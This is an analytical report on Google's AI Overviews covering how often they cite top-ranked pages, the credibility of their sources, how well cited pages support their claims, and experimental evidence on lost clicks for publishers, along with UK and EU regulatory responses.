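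Google's product announcements present the wider range of links as an improvement. In May, Google vice president Budaraju announced changes to how AI answers display links (*5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, 2026). Budaraju also said that fan-out "helps us dive deeper into the web", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (2026). On this view, a low overlap with the top 10 is a sign that the feature works as intended. The overlap does not measure the quality of the extra pages.

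Google's advice to website owners nevertheless stays close to its advice on ordinary rankings. Google (2026) announced its guide to generative search on 15 May, and Montti (2026), in *Google Updates Guidance On AI SEO With More Actionable Advice*, reported an update on 3 December. In the guide, Google answers "In short, yes!" to the question of whether search engine optimization is still relevant. It mainly recommends publishing original material, such as a first-hand review, that a summary of other pages could not replace.

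According to the guide, owners also do not need to create special files for AI systems, such as llms.txt, break their text into small pieces, or rewrite it for machines. They do not need structured data either, which is code that labels the parts of a page for search engines. Seer Interactive similarly reported that the publishers with the most question-and-answer markup in its May sample earned few first citations. But it mainly compared those publishers with Reddit, which differs from them in many other ways, so the markup itself might still help or hurt a little.

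The warning about fan-out matters more in practice, because companies that sell optimization tools encourage customers to find out which sub-queries Gemini generates, and the obvious next step is to write a page for each. Google says that creating such pages primarily to manipulate rankings or AI answers violates its spam policy. It also says the approach is ineffective in the long term, because its systems can recognize a relevant page without an exact match. In Haigler's data, almost every query that Gemini generated was unique, so a page written for one of them might target a search that Gemini never repeats.

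A page can be cited only if it is in Google's index, can appear in search with a snippet, and belongs to a site included in the generative features. In June 2026, Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a test of a Search Console setting that lets owners withdraw their sites from AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google said it would not use the setting as a ranking signal elsewhere in search, so a site that opts out can rank first and never be cited. If many highly ranked sites opted out, the overlap could fall without any change in how Google selects sources. The test began too late to affect either Ahrefs study.

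### The model behind AI Overviews at the end of 2026

Google has changed the model behind AI Overviews several times since 2025. Search consultant Aleyda Solis recorded the move to a custom version of Gemini 2.5 that year, and Gemini 3 became the default in January 2026. Google introduced Gemini 4 Hydrogen in search worldwide on 12 November 2026. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reported that AI Overviews use the new model only for the hardest questions, so most overviews presumably still come from an earlier one.

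Google again promised better links in its announcement, *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026). Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026) quotes Robby Stein, a vice president at Google Search, as saying that Hydrogen "supercharges" fan-out and connects users to "a broader range of helpful links than before". A broader range could mean longer lists of sources, more varied websites or pages from further down the rankings. Citing more varied websites would not by itself lower the top-10 overlap, since the first ten results can come from ten different sites.

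Trackers may detect little of the change because many rely on short keywords, while Google reserves the new model for difficult questions, which tend to be long. Google had also started a core update of its ranking systems two days earlier, so a before-and-after comparison for November would mix the effect of the new model with changes in the rankings. Schwartz objected that the update and the new model should not have overlapped if AI features are as closely tied to ranking as Google says.

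## Whether the cited pages are better or worse than the ranked ones

Researchers who have measured the quality of cited pages disagree, probably because they compared the citations with different sets of ranked links. Cited websites look better than the average link on the first page, which includes a lot of social media. But for health questions, cited pages look slightly worse than the first five results.

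### Credibility ratings

Xu and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings of news websites. Reuters scores 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Cited websites averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all links on the first page. Cited websites scored higher in all 19 subject areas, although the difference was not statistically significant in three.

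Citations from websites that appeared nowhere on the first page lower the overlap, but they scored better on average than the rest (0.758 versus 0.724).

Scores were available for only 60% of the citations and 49% of the first-page links. Most of the unscored links led to social platforms and brands' own websites. The missing scores probably don't reverse the result. If the unscored citations averaged 0.40, for example, the unscored first-page links would have to average about 0.59 to erase the citations' lead.

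The contents of the first page matter more. Platforms with user-generated content, such as YouTube and Facebook, make up a much larger share of the first-page links than of the citations. When Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only websites that a second set of ratings also covers, citations averaged 0.835 on the original score and first-page links 0.827. The first-page average could have risen that much only if many low-scoring websites had dropped out, probably including Facebook, and the cited websites' lead almost disappeared with them. On a third set of ratings, based on the links between news websites, citations scored slightly lower than first-page links, but the difference was not statistically significant.

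Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Rise of AI Search*, partly because of the mix of links on the first page. They ran 11,372 English queries, most of them from collections of real questions, in up to 243 countries in 2024 and 2025. AI Overviews cited significantly fewer high-credibility websites and more low-credibility ones than appeared in the traditional first-page results. But with 2.8 million searches, even a very small difference would be statistically significant.

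The ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources, and covered only about a fifth of the domains. Aral and colleagues also combined its medium and low ratings into a single "low credibility" group. Most of the websites in that group may have been rated medium, as Grossman and colleagues found when they used the same service's ratings to study queries about American politicians. In their study, 11.4% of the sources in AI Overviews and 10.6% of those in organic results were rated medium or low, but only 0.5% and 0.2% were rated low.

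The choice of ranked links explains the disagreement better than these broad categories, which Xu and colleagues suggest as a possible cause. When Xu and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check ratings themselves, cited websites still came out ahead, by 0.106. Aral and colleagues apparently used the ordinary results with text snippets, which would leave out much of the social media that lowered the first-page average for Xu and colleagues. The queries also differed, and half of those in Xu and colleagues' sample were about sports.

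Aral and colleagues also report that AI Overviews cited fewer left-leaning websites and more centrist and right-leaning ones. This result has the same coverage problem, and their "center" group includes websites that Media Bias/Fact Check labels pro-science.

### Government, popular and Google-owned websites

Grossman and colleagues compared types of website instead of credibility scores. For the same query, AI Overviews were significantly less likely than organic search to include government and educational websites, but were more likely to include Google's own sites, mainly google.com and YouTube. They were not significantly more likely to cite websites with security threats.

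AI Overviews also cited popular websites less often than organic search listed them, and the difference was larger for the first source than for the list as a whole. The 1,000 most popular websites supplied 37.8% of organic results and 36.5% of citations. For the first source alone, their share was 52.7% in organic search and 40.0% in AI Overviews.

Aral and colleagues found the reverse, that AI Overviews cite the top 1,000 websites more often and obscure ones less often. They measured popularity with a list from the network company Cisco, which counts how often devices look up a domain, while Grossman and colleagues used Tranco, a ranking designed for research. But even in Aral and colleagues' data, 23.3% of the cited domains were missing from Cisco's top million, compared with 21.2% of those in traditional results. The finding about obscure websites may therefore depend on how one averages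 across queries and countries.

Some reputable publishers may also be less visible for a reason unrelated to the quality of their pages. Websites can block Google-Extended to stop Google from training its Gemini models on their content or using it as a source for the Gemini chatbot. The block does not apply to AI Overviews, but Grossman and colleagues found that websites using it were less likely to be cited there too, though they did not establish why. The chatbot never cited 21 popular publishers that used the block, including Reuters, Nature and the New York Times.

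### Health pages

Agnoli and colleagues compared individual pages, which is more precise than giving every page on a website the same score. They used the 3,611 of HealthBench's 5,000 realistic health conversations that were in English and concerned a health problem. Long questions were not the main reason for the low overlap with the top five results. Google cited 46.7% of those results for single questions of up to 44 words, compared with 44.4% in the full sample.

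| Website | Share of citations | Share of top-five results |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institutes of Health | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| Cleveland Clinic | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Mayo Clinic | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| UK National Health Service | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| WebMD | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Healthline | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Ubie | 1.4% | 0.9% |

Agnoli and colleagues conclude that AI Overviews overrepresent commercial health publishers at the expense of academic and government sources. The shares support this, except for the National Institutes of Health, whose share did not differ significantly. But the Cleveland Clinic, the Mayo Clinic and the two government health services below them in the table got more links in total from the overviews, with 3,101 citations compared with 2,934 places in the top five. Their combined share fell from 20.3% to 13.1% because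 the overviews had more sources. WebMD, Healthline and Ubie gained only 1.6 percentage points between them, so most of the lost share went to other websites.

Agnoli and colleagues assessed the quality of each page using six criteria from two established guides for health websites. The first four come from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and the last two from the Health on the Net code.

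| Criterion | What a page needs | Cited pages that pass | Top-five results that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | A qualified author or reviewer, or a trusted health website | 50% | 50% |
| Attribution | References or links to other sources | 48% | 49% |
| Disclosure | A disclosure statement or a link to a policy | 32% | 35% |
| Currency | A visible date | 63% | 65% |
| Authority | A qualified author or reviewer, or a government or academic publisher | 59% | 64% |
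| Complementarity | A sign that it supplements a doctor's care and does not replace it | 58% | 59% |

Cited pages scored significantly lower on attribution, disclosure, currency and authority, but all the differences are small. The criteria measure openness and credentials rather than the accuracy of the medical advice, so a page with a date, a qualified author and a list of references can score well on them and still be wrong.

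Both groups include the pages that were cited and ranked in the top five, which makes the groups look more alike. If those shared pages passed the authority test as often as the rest of the top five, about 57% of the cited pages outside the top five would pass. That would be seven percentage points below the rate for the top five, rather than five points below.

However, Agnoli and colleagues compared the full list of citations with only the top five results. Pages ranked sixth to tenth may also score lower than the top five, so the gap with a full top 10 could be smaller. They also could not read Reddit and Quora threads, and they left out videos, so their results don't cover YouTube, the most cited website in AI Overviews.

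Xu and colleagues found the opposite for health searches, where cited websites had a credibility score of 0.737 and first-page links had a score of 0.645. That comparison again included every scored link on the first page, and it covered only 74 overviews.

### Whether the cited pages support the text

A citation to an excellent page is of little use if the page does not contain the claim. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of claims in AI Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues, who measured something quite different, estimated that 56.7% of cited statements were supported and 43.3% were not.

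| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Trending US searches | Health questions, median 31 words |
| Unit | A single factual claim | A paragraph or bullet point |
| Pages checked | All readable pages cited in the overview | Only the pages cited for that statement |
| Checked by | Grok 4.1 Fast, a general language model | HallOumi, a model built to verify claims |
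| Unsupported | 11.0% of 98,020 | 43.3% of 12,175 (52.9% before correction) |

Xu and colleagues split each overview into separate claims and looked for each one in the text of every cited page. They found that 7.0% of the claims appeared on none of the pages, cited pages contradicted 2.7%, and the sources conflicted with each other on 1.4%. In one contradiction, an overview described Artemis II as a mission to orbit the Moon, although a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

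The true rate of unsupported claims is probably below 11.0%. Xu and colleagues did not read posts on social platforms, so a claim taken from a Facebook post would count as unsupported. If such posts supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather claims were also wrongly counted as unsupported, because the forecasts on the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them.

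Agnoli and colleagues applied a stricter test. A page counted only if Google had attached it to the statement being checked, and at least half of the statement's factual sentences had to match. One overview failed because it advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the pages cited for that advice recommended it.

HallOumi classified 47.1% of the statements as supported. Two human coders then judged 100 statements, and HallOumi agreed with them on 76.1% of the supported ones and 90.9% of the unsupported ones. Since it missed many supported statements, Agnoli and colleagues corrected the result:

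(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because so few statements were checked by hand. Even its upper end is far below the 89% in the study by Xu and colleagues.

The questions explain some of this difference. Agnoli and colleagues mention a test reported by the New York Times in which HallOumi found 67% of statements supported, 20 points more than for the health questions. But neither the length nor the subject of the questions seems to explain the whole difference. Shorter health questions raised the uncorrected rate only from 47.1% to 49.9%, and Xu and colleagues found that health was the best-supported subject, at 94.8%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the rules about which pages count. If one of Google's eight sources supports a sentence but Google attaches a different one, Xu and colleagues count the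 sentence as supported, while Agnoli and colleagues do not.

The stricter test is closer to what readers experience when they check a particular sentence. Factual statements without a citation made up 20.8% of all statements in the health overviews, and Agnoli and colleagues did not include them in the 56.7%. Overviews with no sources were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%), though the gap was much smaller among short questions. Aral and colleagues found a similar pattern, with references in 92% of AI answers overall but only 50% of those about Covid.

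### Whether better sources go with better answers

An unsupported statement can still be true, so Agnoli and colleagues also tested accuracy. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria for each question, which award points for correct content and deduct points for errors. The researchers used the language model GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews. On average, the overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were due to missing content, and the criteria were designed for somewhat longer chatbot answers. But where physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made at least one of them.

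Source quality had almost no relation to the combined score for accuracy and completeness. The correlation was −0.05 when quality was measured by the *Journal of the American Medical Association* criteria and 0.10 when it was measured by the Health on the Net criteria. Support by the cited pages did not predict the combined score either, with a correlation of 0.01. Agnoli and colleagues did not test whether source quality correlated with support.

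Xu and colleagues describe a source's quality as largely independent of whether it supports the claim it is cited for, but their averages by subject suggest some connection. The five subjects with the best-supported claims (health, politics, science, business and hobbies) are all among the six with the highest credibility scores. This could be because those subjects have more good articles to cite. Within a subject, a claim with a highly rated source might still be no more likely to be supported.

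The health overviews without sources scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness combined, about the same as the 39.2% for those with sources. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely mostly on what it learned in training, or that Google may look for matching pages after the model has written the answer. In either case, citing better pages would improve what readers find when they click, but might not improve the answer.

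## What rankings and citations are worth to websites

Ahrefs found that 38% of pages cited in AI Overviews rank in the top 10. The chance that Google will cite a top-10 page matters more to the page's owner, and the 38% figure doesn't measure it. The value of a ranking or a citation also depends on how many people click. Ranked pages lose many clicks when an AI Overview appears, and its citations seem to bring few back.

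### The chance that Google cites a ranked page

In July 2025, Ahrefs estimated that the page ranked first had about an even chance of being among the top three citations. Ong found a correlation of 0.347 between ranking and citation. Squaring that gives 0.12, so rank accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in citation. But Ong apparently compared only pages within the top 10, so the correlation measures how much it helps to rank second instead of ninth, not how much it helps to be in the top 10 at all.

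Newer figures are similar, though they come from different queries. seoClarity found 43% for the first-ranked page, and Agnoli and colleagues found 44% for the top five health results.

A page in the top 10 can be far more likely to be cited than any one page outside it, even if most citations go to pages outside. Let *s* be the top-10 overlap and *N* the number of other pages that could answer the query. The ten ranked pages share a fraction *s* of the citations, and the *N* others share the rest. An average page in the top 10 is then more likely to be cited than an average page outside it by a factor of

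(*s* / 10) / ((1 − *s*) / *N*) = *sN* / (10(1 − *s*))

The number of citations per overview cancels out.

| Other pages that could answer the query | Advantage at 76% overlap | Advantage at 38% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 29 times | 6 times |
| 1,000 | 317 times | 61 times |
| 10,000 | 3,167 times | 613 times |

If 1,000 pages outside the top 10 could also be cited, a place in the top 10 would remain an advantage until the overlap fell to about 1%. An overlap of 38% is therefore a poor reason to give up on rankings.

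The advantage of top-10 pages is measured against the average page outside the top 10, and most of those pages have almost no chance of being cited. The difference between pages ranked tenth and eleventh is much smaller. In seoClarity's data, the page ranked first was only about six times as likely to be cited as the page ranked twentieth. Even that may overstate the effect of rank itself, because a clear and relevant page is likely to both rank high and be cited.

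### What an overview does to clicks

The best evidence on clicks comes from a randomized experiment. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 paid participants in the United States who used Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for up to two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 participants, removed every AI Overview for 374 and moved the other results up to fill the space, and sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode.

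The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an overview to someone who could not see it, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kinds of search with and without an overview.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search, if Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click, if Google produced an overview | 72% | 54% |
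| Clicks to other websites per search, if Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Overviews thus cut organic clicks by 38% and made searches without a click 33% more common. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), a summary for a seminar in July, gives revised effects of 39.8% and 34.5%. The third row is a check on the method. It covers results pages where the extension changed nothing, and the two groups behaved almost identically on them.

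The click count includes clicks on links inside the overview, so the loss already accounts for visitors sent by citations. People also did not search more often when they saw overviews, so extra searches did not make up for the fewer clicks per search. Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. Across all searches, the average was 0.52 clicks per search with overviews and 0.64 without them, so websites as a group lost almost a fifth of their clicks from Google.

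Nearly all the loss came from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. The figures below are the clicks per search on the first three organic results when an overview appeared there.

| Organic rank | Overview shown at the top | Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The first result lost the most clicks, but the second and third lost at least as large a share of theirs. Ranking first brings about half as many clicks under an overview, but still three times as many as ranking second. Clicks did not change when the overview appeared lower on the page, but Google does not place overviews at random, so those searches may be ones where people click anyway.

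Participants without overviews reported being just as satisfied with Google and finding information just as easily. Over 95% of participants in both groups noticed no change or were unsure. According to Agarwal and Sen, visitors who clicked through to websites stayed about as long in both groups, which contradicts Google's claim that overviews send websites better visitors. Clicks on ads did not change measurably, so Google seems to have kept its ad clicks while other websites lost visits. Xu and colleagues found display ads on at least 50.6% of the pages that overviews cite.

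The experiment has some limits. It left out phones, where an overview fills more of the screen, and people who take paid surveys may search differently from others. The switch to Gemini 3 and the bug that removed some overviews' sources both happened during the study. Two weeks is also too short to show whether people's trust in overviews changes over time.

The results for AI Mode are much less certain. Participants clicked through to websites 0.36 times per search, but many dropped out or installed other extensions to get ordinary search back. Those who stayed probably liked AI Mode more than most people would.

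### What a citation brings

Agarwal and Sen report that citations in overviews brought about 8% of all clicks. If they mean clicks from results pages with an overview, the citations in an overview together got 8% of the 0.38 clicks per search, or about 0.03. If they mean clicks from all results pages, the citations together got about 0.10 clicks per search. With nine citations, a typical number, each cited page got an average of between 0.3 and 1.1 clicks per hundred searches. The first organic result got 12 per hundred even with an overview above it.

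*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing records and reports that people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to a results page with an AI Overview. That 1% covers all the citations together, so the average cited page gets far fewer clicks than that. A citation near the front of the list, or one visible without clicking "Show more", presumably gets more than the average.

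No one has yet randomized which pages an overview cites, so the effect of a citation on the cited website remains uncertain. The commercial data that come closest are in Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), which covers 53 brands and 2.43 billion organic impressions, or times that Google showed a link. For informational queries, the agency found these rates:

| Results page | Organic clicks per 1,000 impressions |
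|---|---|
| No AI Overview | 33.5 |
| AI Overview that cites the brand | 20.7 |
| AI Overview that does not cite the brand | 9.4 |

Cited brands got 120% more clicks per impression than uncited ones. The citation doesn't explain the whole difference, because brands that rank high get more clicks and are also more likely to be cited. For transactional queries, where people want to buy something, Seer Interactive found that cited brands had a lower click-through rate than uncited ones in December 2025 (1.65% versus 2.15%). A citation is unlikely to drive buyers away, so the queries where brands were cited must differ in other ways from those where they weren't.

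### Studies without random assignment

Other click studies compare searches with and without an overview. The best-known result comes from the Pew Research Center, which found that 8% of users who saw an AI summary clicked an ordinary link, half the rate of users who did not see one (Fortune, 2025). Pew also found that people ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one, according to TechWyse's *Google Claims AI Search Features Send Billions of Weekly Clicks*.

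The experiment allows a rough test of the usual objection that Google shows overviews for simple questions, which lead to fewer clicks anyway. Among participants who saw Google as usual, searches with an overview had 40% fewer clicks than searches without one (0.38 versus 0.63). The true effect of the overviews was a 38% reduction, so a simple comparison would have given nearly the right answer in that sample. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* also found fewer clicks on searches with overviews after allowing for differences between users and for the kinds of query that tend to produce them.

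Ahrefs estimated in December 2025 that an overview cuts the click-through rate of the page ranked first by 58%. The experiment found a 48% reduction for overviews at the top of the page (0.12 versus 0.23). The two figures are similar, which suggests that the page ranked first loses about half of its clicks. The experiment's estimate is more reliable because random assignment rules out most other explanations for the drop.

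*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studied one large website, Wikipedia. It compared English articles with the corresponding articles in other languages while Google was introducing overviews in the United States. Overviews presumably did not yet affect the articles in other languages. English articles lost about 15% of their traffic, though some of that loss could reflect other changes that affected English readers at the same time, such as the growth of chatbots. Wikipedia is one of the sources that overviews cite most often, so the citations evidently did not make up for the lost visits.

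Seer Interactive's monthly series suggests the losses eased in early 2026. The organic click-through rate for queries with an overview fell from 3.2% in January 2025 to 1.3% in December, then rose to 2.4% in February 2026. The rate for queries without an overview also rose over those two months, from 3.2% to 3.8%, so part of the recovery was probably unrelated to overviews.

Trends in the series are less reliable because Seer Interactive checked only once, near the end, whether each query had an overview, and applied the answer to all the earlier months. A query that gained its overview in autumn 2025 therefore counts as an overview query in January 2025 too. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) also noted that the click-through rate for July 2025 was 0.57% in earlier data and 1.8% in the new chart. Seer Interactive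 had added brands and new types of query between the two, so joining the old figures to the new ones would show a large recovery that came mostly from the change in sample.

The click-through rate can also fall without a loss of clicks. Between September and October 2025, the rate for cited brands on informational queries dropped from 2.52% to 1.21%, but their clicks stayed at about 400,000. Their impressions had doubled, perhaps because overviews cited these brands for more queries. Seer Interactive presents the whole autumn decline as the result of rising impressions rather than a loss of clicks, although clicks fell by a quarter in November.

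Figures for total traffic are the weakest evidence of how overviews affect websites. Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, but Google launched AI Overviews only in May 2024. The same article reports that up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website. Most of those searches would probably have ended that way without overviews, since in the experiment 60% of searches ended without a click when overviews were shown and 50% did when they weren't.

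### The first click data from Google

Website owners could not see their clicks from AI Overviews until 1 December 2026. The reports announced in June in Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) counted only impressions. The click data added in December combine AI Overviews with AI Mode, so they do not give a click-through rate for AI Overviews alone.

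Google says that half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI features have a higher click-through rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, checked a number of websites, mostly publishers, and found that most did not. AI impressions had risen on every site, while click-through rates had fallen on most. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, reported a similar result for ten sites. Neither sample is representative, and the other half of sites could be doing much worse without contradicting Google's statement. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, found that some of the rates shared online were worse than those for normal search, some were equal and some were better.

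Some of the disagreement comes from the mix of pages. In *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages*, Southern (2026) found that AI features had a lower click-through rate than regular results across whole sites, but a higher rate when compared on the same pages, for every page type except homepages. An invented site shows how both can be true.

| | Regular results | AI features |
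|---|---|---|
| Homepage | 300 clicks from 1,000 impressions (30%) | 10 clicks from 100 impressions (10%) |
| Articles | 20 clicks from 1,000 impressions (2%) | 57 clicks from 1,900 impressions (3%) |
| Whole site | 320 clicks from 2,000 impressions (16%) | 67 clicks from 2,000 impressions (3.4%) |

People who search for a company by name usually click its homepage, which raises the average click rate for regular results. AI features show mostly articles, so their average is lower even though each article has a higher click rate there. A site owner needs both comparisons, because the overall averages make citations look nearly worthless, while the rates for articles alone don't show how few clicks citations bring.

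Even good click-through rates in these reports are compatible with the experiment, because Search Console counts the clicks a site received from AI features but not the clicks it would have received without an overview. Wilson-Beales also points out that an overview can contain a box of news headlines, and that Google does not explain whether clicks on those headlines count as AI clicks.

### Competing advice

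Companies that sell optimization software tend to advise website owners to cover the related searches that Google may run and to make videos. Google advises owners to stick to ordinary search optimization and publish original material. The evidence supports Google's advice as a starting point, although Google has its own reasons to discourage attempts to influence its answers.

A high rank brings clicks whether or not an overview appears, so improving a page's rank helps its owner even if Google never cites the page. Pages that rank well are also cited more often, though no experiment has shown that a better rank causes more citations. If both come from the quality of the page, improving the page should help with both, but tricks that raise only the rank might not lead to more citations.

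The evidence modestly supports covering related sub-topics, since fan-out probably explains some of the citations from outside the top 10. Surfer found that pages ranking for several related searches were cited more often, but such pages also tend to belong to strong websites with thorough articles. It is reasonable to add a section to an existing page if readers need it, but not to write a separate page for every predicted sub-query, which risks breaking Google's spam policy.

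YouTube is the most cited website in AI Overviews, but arguments for making videos often confuse its share of citations with the chance that Google will cite a particular new video. If a tenth of citations go to YouTube, all the relevant videos compete for about one place in an overview with nine citations. Viewers who click also arrive at YouTube, not the company's own website. Video makes more sense for a brand that wants to demonstrate its product than for a publisher that relies on advertising on its own pages.

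Seer Interactive also advises websites to look for queries without an overview, where the click-through rate for informational searches rose from 2.93% to 3.97% during 2025. The agency suspects a selection effect, in which overviews take over easily answered questions and the remaining queries come from people who were always more likely to click. The higher rate therefore does not mean that these queries bring more visitors in total, and Google could later add an overview to any of them.

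Website owners have good reason to check whether citations bring visitors or sales before paying for more. Extra citations may be valuable as publicity, but none of these studies measured that. Owners can now compare a tool's citation counts with actual AI clicks in Search Console, though they have to export the reports by hand because other software cannot yet retrieve them.

### Opting out and the competition inquiries

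The Search Console setting lets websites withdraw from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the overviews in Discover, Google's feed of recommended articles, according to Digital Applied (2026). Google introduced it after an order by the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Southern (2026) reported in June, in *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*, that the CMA also requires Google to attribute publishers' content more clearly. Stan (2026) reported in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google is not allowed to lower the ranking of sites that opt out and has said it will offer the controls worldwide.

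A publisher that opts out of AI Overviews is unlikely to regain the clicks it lost to them. If one publisher withdraws, Google can still write the overview from other pages and will show it above the publisher's link. The publisher loses the clicks from its citations and gains little unless many others withdraw too. Agarwal and Sen make a similar argument and suggest more prominent source links or payments to publishers as other possible remedies.

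One site that left Google's AI features estimated that they had been sending 21% of its clicks, and clicks on its regular listings may have risen after it left (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). That share is much higher than the 8% in the experiment, but a single site can differ widely from the average. Wilson-Beales advises publishers to add up their AI clicks before deciding whether to leave. The total is the most they could lose directly, because some of those readers would find the site through ordinary results instead.

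In addition to the opt-out, the UK's CMA required Google in June to rank organic results objectively, according to Saran's *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search* (2026). In late October, the CMA was still analysing a proposed rule on users' choice of search engine (*Google's general search services*, 2026), though the rule does not deal specifically with AI Overviews.

The European Commission was still conducting its examination on 20 November 2026, when Radsch (2026) listed it in *No Cure Without Evidence?* alongside inquiries in the UK, Brazil and India. Radsch, who works for an organization that campaigns against monopolies, argues that Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives these authorities the evidence that a US court lacked in September 2025, when it refused to order an opt-out for publishers because no publisher had testified. Agarwal and Sen themselves say their results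 do not establish a violation of competition law.
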